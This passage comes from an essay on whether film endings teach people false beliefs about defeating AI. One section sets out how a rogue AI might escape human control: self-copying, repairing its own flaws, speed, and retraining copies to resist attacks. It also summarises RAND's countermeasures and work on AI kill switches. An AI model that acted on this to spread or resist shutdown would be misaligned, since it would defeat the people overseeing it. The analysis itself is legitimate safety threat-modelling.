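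Stuxnet's makers must have known in detail what equipment the plant used. The security company Symantec traced early work on the program to 2005, and the *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested it on centrifuges of the same type. Stuxnet met the sixth condition by staying hidden rather than by acting quickly, since for months the operators seem to have thought their machines were unreliable. After all this preparation, it probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and Iran replaced them.

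On 19 July 2024 a mistake did far more widespread damage within an hour and a half. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a routine update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. The software then tried to read memory it should not have touched, which crashed Windows. The update was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The Stack gives Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected devices. Airlines grounded planes and hospitals cancelled operations. Communications of the ACM adds that some American emergency call centres were out of action for hours.

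Those machines met all the conditions for a successful attack, though no attacker was involved. Customers had installed the software themselves, given it deep access to Windows, and mostly let it update automatically. The flaw was in every copy, and the machines crashed before anybody could react. An enemy would have had to spend most of their effort gaining the access that CrowdStrike already had.

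The failure affected less than 1% of all Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, because most people don't use CrowdStrike's software. Macs were unaffected, and so was any computer that stayed switched off until CrowdStrike withdrew the update. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows installations were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). A virus like Levinson's would therefore disable the aliens' systems for a limited time, perhaps hours or days, so it makes sense that the humans in *Independence Day* have a nuclear missile and several squadrons of jets ready to attack before the systems recover.

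### A target that can find its own flaws

The company that runs a language model can withdraw or replace it on all its servers, much as CrowdStrike could update its customers' computers, so it needs no virus as long as it controls those servers. Films usually start after people have lost that control. A capable AI would then be harder to attack than a plant full of centrifuges, for three reasons.

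An AI can be in many places, because a trained network is a set of files and a copy works as well as the original. The attackers would have to find every copy without knowing how many there were, and any they missed could make more.

It may also repair its own security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that AI models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could fix their own systems before others had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

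Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. People, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. If the unchecked reports are similar, 62.4% of the 6,202, or nearly 3,900, are serious flaws.

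Repairs were much slower. By late May, the projects' maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in these figures and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic explained that maintainers normally get 90 days, that some repairs go unannounced, and that many maintainers are overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

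This bottleneck might not help human attackers for long. The maintainers are often volunteers who have to understand a stranger's report and then design a repair, but companies using another Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. An AI defending servers it controlled would, like those companies, not have to wait for anyone else, although a hasty repair could crash its own machines, as CrowdStrike's update crashed its customers'. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also describes using models to discover critical flaws in browsers and operating systems and to write the patches.

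Schneier also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. If he was right, more models already had this skill than Anthropic suggested, which makes Levinson's plan look worse.

The third reason is speed, since a person typing on a laptop would be slow compared with an AI. CrowdStrike's engineers did well to withdraw a bad update after 78 minutes, but a program that watches its own servers could isolate a failing one in seconds. Several of Anthropic's partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's multi-step simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI expects attackers to use AI "at unprecedented speed and scale", sometimes with no human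 involvement.

### Flaws that remain

An AI can be good at finding software flaws and still run on software that has them. In November, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest security model had helped to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Only months earlier, Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws after an unusually thorough search by another strong model. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but the earlier search evidently missed others. A rogue AI's servers would probably have undiscovered flaws too, and people could look for them with their own AI models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the company's new model as trained to find and validate such flaws within limits set by its users. With a tool like that, Levinson's part of the plan would be more believable than it was in 1996.

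The trained network may have weaknesses that are harder to repair than a faulty line of code. Retraining KataGo, for instance, stopped one attack but left the program open to variations of it. An input that reliably makes one copy of a network fail should also defeat every identical copy, because they all contain the same numbers. The attackers would still have to get the input to each copy, and the AI could protect itself by retraining some of its copies so that they differed.

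Copies also need suitable hardware. The leading models of 2026 require large numbers of specialised processors, which need electricity, cooling and people to replace broken parts. Copying the files to a million home computers would preserve the AI, but most of those computers couldn't run it at a useful speed. Cutting the power to a data centre requires no compatible code or knowledge of the network inside, but it works only if people know which data centre to choose and can still reach the switch.

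### RAND's three options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considered what could be done if those conditions no longer held. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread or was about to spread around the world, and that it was an imminent and catastrophic danger. He looked only at measures that might have a global effect and that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, and listed what would have to be true for each to work.

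The most drastic is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Four assumptions must all hold:

- The pulse does enough damage to the equipment the AI depends on.
- There are enough weapons and the means to deliver them.
- The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to survive and keep fighting.
- Other nuclear powers don't take it for a first strike and retaliate.

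Each is doubtful. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably, and a building with metal walls and no windows reduces it about tenfold. One explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering even a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. The pulse would probably do more damage to power grids than to computers inside buildings, and people need the grids too.

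The second option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. The internet has hardly any central points for doing this, because its designers wanted it to survive the loss of any part. Many of the organisations that would need to help are outside the United States. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be more feasible, but a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet, roughly as in *Independence Day*, where the American military arranges a worldwide counterattack by Morse code.

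Vermeer's third option comes closest to the virus of the films. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would track down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. A hunter strong enough to win might be as hard to control as the rogue AI, and restrictions that kept it under control might make it too weak. But its owners could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into. Vermeer thought these tools more likely to succeed than the other two options, but called them highly speculative.

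He concluded that existing technical tools probably wouldn't stop an AI that had already spread worldwide, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters all the more because there may be no good response to one.

The study is preliminary and gives no probabilities. It deals with the worst case, an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which no system could do in 2026. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though he thought they would probably be critical to an overall strategy. His pessimism therefore applies to the situation in which films usually use the virus, when the enemy is everywhere and only hours remain.

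Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that AI companies were building emergency brakes for an earlier stage, when a system gets out of control. Researchers didn't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

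## Whether audiences learn these beliefs from fiction

If films teach a human-advantage belief, many people should hold one. The closest thing to a count is a May 2024 survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). It covered 825 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The paper defines a system as having subjective experience if it experiences things, such as sights, sounds, pleasure or pain, from its own point of view.

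Respondents judged, for each of thirteen tasks, whether an AI system would need subjective experience to do it at least as well as a skilled human. They could answer "requires", "does not require" or "I don't know". About 420 adults and 280 researchers answered for each task. The table gives the percentage who chose "requires", with "I don't know" answers included in the total.

| Task for an AI system | Public | AI researchers |
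|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Pass fair sentences as a judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a book that captures the human condition | 56% | 34% |
| Make a film that moves you deeply | 51% | 30% |
| Compose music that evokes complex emotions in you | 46% | 27% |
| Teach | 38% | 23% |
| Help run a political campaign | 33% | 20% |
| Develop an important scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
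| Chat online without the other person noticing | 31% | 21% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 27% | 19% |
| Write a bestselling novel | 26% | 16% |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 24% | 13% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

These figures don't show how many people think AI can do these things. Someone might believe that a judge needs no subjective experience and still expect an AI to be a bad judge. Of the adults who estimated the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, at least half put it at 5% or lower. Anyone who gave 5% and thinks therapy requires subjective experience should, to be consistent, give AI at most a 5% chance of matching a skilled therapist. So many people probably believed in 2024 that machines lacked something a therapist needs. They didn't expect this to last forever, since the median estimate for 2100 was 60%.

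The definition may have raised the numbers because it covers seeing and hearing as well as feeling. A respondent could have chosen "requires" only because a therapist has to notice a shaking voice.

Answers differed greatly when the wording mentioned emotions. Only 26% of the public thought that writing a bestselling novel required subjective experience, but 56% thought so of a book that makes readers empathise deeply with its characters, even though most bestsellers also make readers care about a character. People seem to have thought that a machine could calculate how to write a commercial success but would need feelings to write a book with emotional depth.

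Of the tasks in the survey, making money and winning votes are the closest to a struggle for power, and most of the public thought a machine could do both without subjective experience. The survey therefore supports the first half of a human-advantage belief, that the machine lacks something, better than the second, that it would lose as a result. People also didn't expect feelings to cripple a machine the way they cripple Rayna and the Cybermen; 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed.

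One of the thirteen tasks has since had a fair test. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a human character. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The 31% who thought such a chat required subjective experience were therefore wrong, unless GPT-4.5 had it.

The researchers were less likely than the public to think that any of the tasks required subjective experience. Only 6.2% of those invited took part, so their answers may not be typical of the field.

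Some of the public's doubt about AI has little to do with ability. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants read about a "digital human" with exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as a biological one, yet credited it with only about half as much sentience.

### Marking an AI's logic

People's general opinion of AI may also affect how they judge a particular piece of its work. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 129 students in China two short texts on why Chinese children lack critical thinking, one written by a student and the other by the chatbot Wenxin Yiyan. Nobody told the participants which was which, but about nine in ten guessed correctly. They rated each text's logical argument from 1 to 5. Among participants who had just heard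 a half-hour lecture on logic, the AI text averaged 3.46 and the human text 3.78. Among the rest, the averages were 3.56 and 4.20.

In a second test, with more than 200 volunteers, half gave the AI's text the lower mark and about a third gave it the higher one. The volunteers' opinions of the logic of AI writing in general predicted the difference between their two marks better than their opinions of its style or creativity did. Cun and colleagues conclude that preconceptions influence the marks.

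That may be so, but there are other explanations. The AI's text cited studies that didn't exist, so it may have deserved a low mark. The volunteers seem to have given their general opinion after reading the two texts, which could have shaped it. The published averages are also the reverse of what would be expected, possibly because the column headings were swapped. On a six-point scale, volunteers who preferred the AI's text rated AI's logic at 3.46, and those who preferred the student's rated it at 3.76.

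If students do distrust AI's logic, they probably did not learn this from "I, Mudd". Norman breaks down because he is too logical, whereas the students who marked the AI down complained that it lacked coherent reasoning.

### False facts from stories

The best evidence that fiction can teach people falsehoods comes from experiments on general knowledge. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing claims about the real world, some of them wrong, and then take a general knowledge test. In three experiments, readers gave both right and wrong answers from the stories. Rereading the stories increased the effect. After a week, it was strongest for questions that had also been in the first test. Readers knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading them also made people more likely to believe they had known the answers before the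 experiment, even when the answers were wrong.

A later experiment tested whether already knowing a fact protects people from errors in fiction. *More than true or false* describes how participants answered questions such as which ocean is the largest, came back two weeks later to read stories containing plausible mistakes, and then answered the questions again. Fazio and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, found that the stories misled people as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't. The stories misled even those who had first answered correctly with the highest confidence.

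Warnings don't help much either. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, told students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on those errors just as much as without a warning. Simpler stories, which left readers more attention to spare, made no difference. Readers picked up fewer errors, but still some, when they had to signal each one they noticed, which few people do while watching a film.

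Viewers have to infer from a film's events that machines can't cope with contradictions, since no film states it outright. Readers do make inferences from fiction. The stories in *Inferring facts from fiction* contained pairs of references that readers could combine into a conclusion. In an invented example, one sentence says that a ship is crossing the world's largest ocean and a later one says that it is in the middle of the Atlantic, which together imply that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Readers who combined such sentences added the conclusion to their general knowledge, whether or not it was true.

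This evidence shows that people learn from stories they know are fiction, but it is weaker support for the idea that they learn from endings. A novelist has no reason to invent the size of an ocean, so trusting the novel about it is sensible and usually right. However, everybody expects the author to make up the villain's defeat. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) proposes several mental mechanisms that mostly keep fact and fiction apart, such as reasoning about the content and remembering where it came from. Both of these ought to help audiences treat a scene of an android with smoke coming out of its head as fiction.

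Those defences may be weaker when people have no experience to check the fiction against, and nobody has experienced a contest with a machine cleverer than every human. Duke University's *Scholarly Works* lists a May 2026 paper, *Imagine this*, on how people use memories of fiction to imagine situations they have never experienced.

### How far a story changes minds

Research on persuasion deals with opinions rather than isolated facts, which makes it more relevant to these endings. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments on transportation, their term for the feeling of being absorbed in a story. In their main story, a psychiatric patient on a day's leave stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers then rated how absorbed they had been and gave their views on related subjects. The more absorbed readers agreed more with beliefs the story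 implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also circled less when asked to mark anything in the text that seemed false. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made little difference.

Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) found a similar result for reading itself in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*. They told some of their 1,742 participants that a short story was based on true events and others that it was invented, and the two groups read it in the same way.

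Most of Green and Brock's evidence is correlational, so people who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping. Absorption also does not explain the general knowledge results. In *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, people picked up more errors from a list of statements than from an engaging story, perhaps because readers following a plot pay less attention to incidental details. In these endings, though, the machine's weakness is central to the plot, so absorbed viewers would be unlikely to miss it.

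Combining many experiments gives an idea of the usual size of the effect. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled 37 studies of beliefs, with 7,376 participants. The correlation between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it was r = 0.17. For two groups of equal size, this converts to a difference in standard deviations:

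d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / 0.985 ≈ 0.35.

A random person who has encountered the story has about a 60% chance of agreeing with it more than a random person who hasn't, assuming beliefs follow a bell curve in both groups. If the story had no effect, the chance would be 50%. Whether the story was fiction didn't consistently change the effect.

Health stories had a smaller effect. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found r = 0.063, which gives about 54% instead of 60%. Stories in audio or video had a measurable effect, while printed ones did not, so audiences may learn somewhat more from films than that average suggests. But unlike a thriller, many of the stories in this kind of research were written to persuade.

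Stage magic offers a closer parallel. In *Fake science*, people watched a performer apparently use psychology to work out which hand held a coin. The average viewer had been unsure whether anyone could do this by reading tiny facial expressions or by subtle suggestion, but afterwards thought it possible. Similar tricks presented as psychic powers had not changed people's belief in the paranormal. Viewers seem to accept an extraordinary human ability more readily when it has a scientific-sounding explanation, and Spock usually supplies one. Unlike an audience for fiction, however, these viewers believed they were watching something real.

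### Studies of films and machines

Few researchers have looked at films and AI together, and their questions have mostly been about whether fictional machines are friendly.

In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants watched one of two videos, in which a speaker argued either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Each video moved viewers' beliefs in the intended direction. Those who came to think that robots could be conscious expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff, and were more interested in having a robot companion. They also gave more often to a pro-robot organisation, but that difference could be due to chance. A short video can therefore change, at least briefly, whether people believe robots can be conscious. However, these videos presented arguments rather than stories, so the experiment doesn't show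 whether fiction has the same effect.

The surveys included direct questions about films. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, another study from 2025, participants reported whether they had seen AI shown as a villain in films, forums or news. They also reported how often they had seen this, how unpleasant it was and how immersed they had felt. *Great Expectations?*, from 2019, used a list of 16 films and series with robots. Participants ticked the ones they had seen, said how well they remembered them, and rated the main robots from negative to positive. They also said how strongly they agreed that robots in science fiction are against humans.

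None of these questions concerns how the machine loses. A person who remembers the Terminator as a terrifying killer gets the same score whether she attributes its defeat to luck, courage or machines' lack of emotion. Surveys like these also can't separate cause from effect, because people who already fear robots may choose different films or remember the frightening ones better.

No study seems to have tested whether endings in which love, a paradox or a virus defeats a machine change what viewers believe about real machines.

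### An experiment that would test it

Such a study would not be hard to design. Participants would watch the same film about a dangerous AI up to the last ten minutes, and chance would decide which ending each of them saw:

- **Missing quality:** the machine loses because it cannot understand love.
- **Power cut:** the machine loses because engineers find the right data centre and switch it off, and nobody mentions anything it lacks.
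- **Machine wins:** the people's plan fails.

A fourth group would watch a film of the same length with no AI in it. All the groups would answer questions a week before the film, just after it and six weeks later. Some questions would be about ability, such as how likely an AI is to predict what a person in love will do. Others would be about how likely people are to stop a powerful AI that has turned on them. A viewer's estimates could rise on the second kind of question without changing on the first.

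The effect of the missing quality is then

(after − before, missing quality) − (after − before, power cut).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the average estimate of people's chances rises from 50% to 58% after the ending in which the machine fails to understand love, and from 50% to 55% after the power-cut ending. Seeing people win by any means would then account for 5 points of the first rise, and the machine's failure to understand love for the other 3. A researcher who tested only the first ending would attribute all 8 points to that failure.

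Participants who guess the study's purpose may give the answers they think the researcher wants, so the questions would have to be mixed with others on unrelated subjects, and some participants could skip the first round. A writing task would also help. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether reading about AI in human terms would lead people to write about it that way. Before and after reading a packet of articles, participants answered questions about AI and described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words. Viewers of the film could write down how they would try to stop a dangerous machine, and someone who had absorbed the lesson might start by looking for what the machine lacks.

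The number of viewers depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two endings, at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people for each ending. With Braddock and Dillard's 0.35, that is about 130. But two versions of one film differ much less than a story and no story. If the difference were as small as the average for health stories, about 0.13, the study would need nearly 1,000 people for each ending, and about 1,300 if a quarter of them failed to return after six weeks.

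Even a clear result from an experiment with one film wouldn't show the effect of seeing fifty. Most adults have also already seen many endings in which emotion, creativity or paradox defeats an AI. If the film didn't change participants' beliefs, that might be because people don't learn from these endings, or because the participants had already learned all they would from them years ago. People who have watched very little science fiction would be the most informative viewers.

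### Other sources of the belief

People could have come to think that machines lack something without learning it from films. People who used home computers in the 1980s learned that one mistyped character could stop a program. Someone who has watched a screen freeze may find it natural that a sentence could freeze an android. This explanation fits stories in which a paradox defeats the machine much better than stories in which love does.

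If it is right, experience of newer systems should weaken the belief. In Cun and colleagues' study, frequent AI users did rate AI's logic slightly higher than occasional users did, at 3.69 against 3.49 on the six-point scale, but people who think well of AI may use it more for that reason. The lower figures for AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey also fit. AI researchers have probably seen at least as much science fiction as everyone else, so the gap might have been smaller if films were the main influence. But their professional knowledge could have corrected what the films taught them.

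People may also want to believe that they have something machines don't. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin studied this in *The AI Effect* (2023). According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they first had 200 people rate humans and AI on 20 human attributes. People saw only a small gap on ten of them, including logic, memory and language, and a large one on the other ten, including humour, love, morality and having a personality. Then about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the second ten as more essential than those who had read about trees, but they did not rate logic or language as less essential. Just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

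Humour, love and morality also defeat the machines in "I, Mudd", *A Wrinkle in Time* and "The Ultimate Computer". Perhaps writers and audiences both respond to clever machines by stressing the qualities that still seem uniquely human. The artwork experiment in *Defending humankind* supports the idea that such feelings affect judgment, because the label effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans are creative.

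But people can rate love as essential to being human without expecting it to defeat an AI. Santoro and Monin also collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, so their participants were reading about AI, not using it. By contrast, pilyoung, in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, summarises a later study in which people who had seen what ChatGPT could do began to doubt that human minds were unique, even in their capacity to feel. Later experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization* found that machines' social and emotional skills led people to see a humanlike mind in them, and then to judge actual people as less human and treat them worse. The effect was weaker when the machine also had abilities no human could have. So AI can make people either insist on their distinctiveness or doubt it, and reading about AI's progress may have a different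 effect from a long conversation with a chatbot.

In *Conditional Values* (2026), a comparison across countries, the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI was a belief that science and technology bring benefits. Removing that question lowered the statistical model's AUC by about 0.02, meaning that when the model compared a random person with a favourable view to a random person without one, it ranked them wrongly about two more times in every hundred. The effect was modest, but no other question mattered as consistently. Someone who distrusts technology in general may therefore have a low opinion of AI without having seen any films about it.

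Finally, the stories may repeat what people already thought. In 1637, more than 250 years before cinema, René Descartes argued that a machine might do some things better than any human being but could always be recognized as a machine, because it could never respond sensibly to everything people said to it. Ada Lovelace's remark about originality also predates every film, so films can't have created these beliefs, though they may have spread them or kept them alive after computers changed. The experiment with different endings would show whether a film can strengthen a belief today, but not why the writer already held it.

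### Fables about dignity and bureaucracy

Hermann (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* that science fiction tells dramas for a human audience rather than assessing technology, and that its AI is often humanlike or autonomous because the drama requires it. On this view, Alpha 60 represents a government that treats people as data, and asking whether a Gamma 60 could have been destroyed by talking to it misses the point.

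The defence works very well for some episodes. In "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967), two planets wage war by computer simulation, and citizens the computer counts as casualties walk into disintegration chambers. Kirk destroys the chambers and the computers because he objects to people serving the priorities of machines. *Star Trek (1966-69)* points out that he isn't against technology, since his own ship's computer works quietly in the background. The episode is a fable about bureaucracy that contains no mistake about computers, and its horror comes from the simulation working perfectly.

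In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) goes further and blames literal readers for much of today's fear of AI. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a nation destroys everything invented in the previous 271 years because it fears that its machines will evolve. Butler explained that he was showing how a false analogy can seem convincing. Alan Turing nevertheless cited the novel in 1951 when he wrote that machines could be expected to take control. Heffernan thinks that Turing mistook satire for prediction, that the AI industry has done the same ever since, and that this distracts people from the environmental and social damage the industry causes.

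Tracing the fear to *Erewhon* shows that readers as able as Turing can take fiction to be about real machines, although an idea that started in a satire may still be true. Critics can also read fiction this way. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", ends with the return of love, tears and laughter, and Heffernan comments that none of these "can be mechanically computed". That is a literal claim about machines, but the lovers in the play are robots, though organic ones. The essay on *Star Trek* likewise attributes M-5's defeat to the usual failings of computers, such as a lack of human intuition, although M-5 shut itself down over a murder.

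Two critics are too few to generalize from, but they suggest that people can read a story as a fable and still pick up its picture of machines. Readers of Aesop know enough about foxes not to believe that they talk, but few viewers in 1967 knew that much about computers. The later parodies suggest that audiences came to find the liar paradox silly as a weapon. Stories in which love defeats the machine have been parodied less, and the figures for therapists and judges suggest that the belief behind them is still respectable.

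### The complaint that films flatter AI

Other critics think films have taught people the opposite. In *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, the novelist John Scalzi complains that films led people to expect intelligent machines, but the AI industry delivered chatbots that recommended putting glue on pizza. In *Star Wars*, the robot C-3PO hides in a closet, lies to the soldiers who find him and talks his way out. Scalzi doesn't believe a language model could devise this plan unless it was already in its data, and he considers real AI less intelligent than a chicken.

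Scalzi was writing in about 2024, and the proofs of 2026 have since refuted the remark about the chicken, but the complaint was partly fair at the time. Scalzi also expected films to start showing AI as messy and confidently wrong, like the chatbots people were then using. But chatbots change within months, much faster than a film can be made. A screenwriter who based a villain's weakness on the pizza advice would be giving a future machine the faults of an old one, as "I, Mudd" did.

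Films may also make AI look too dangerous. Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction* cites a German poll in which 76% of people aged 16 and over named the Terminator when asked which intelligent machines they knew from films, books or comics. The poll measured what people remember rather than what they expect, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky both worried about how easily such scenes come to mind.

In *The Terminator*, the machine is nearly unstoppable until the end, when a waitress crushes it in a hydraulic press. A viewer who treated the film as accurate would overestimate both how soon such machines will arrive and how easily one person could stop them. A poll that measured only fear of AI would pick up the first mistake but miss the second.
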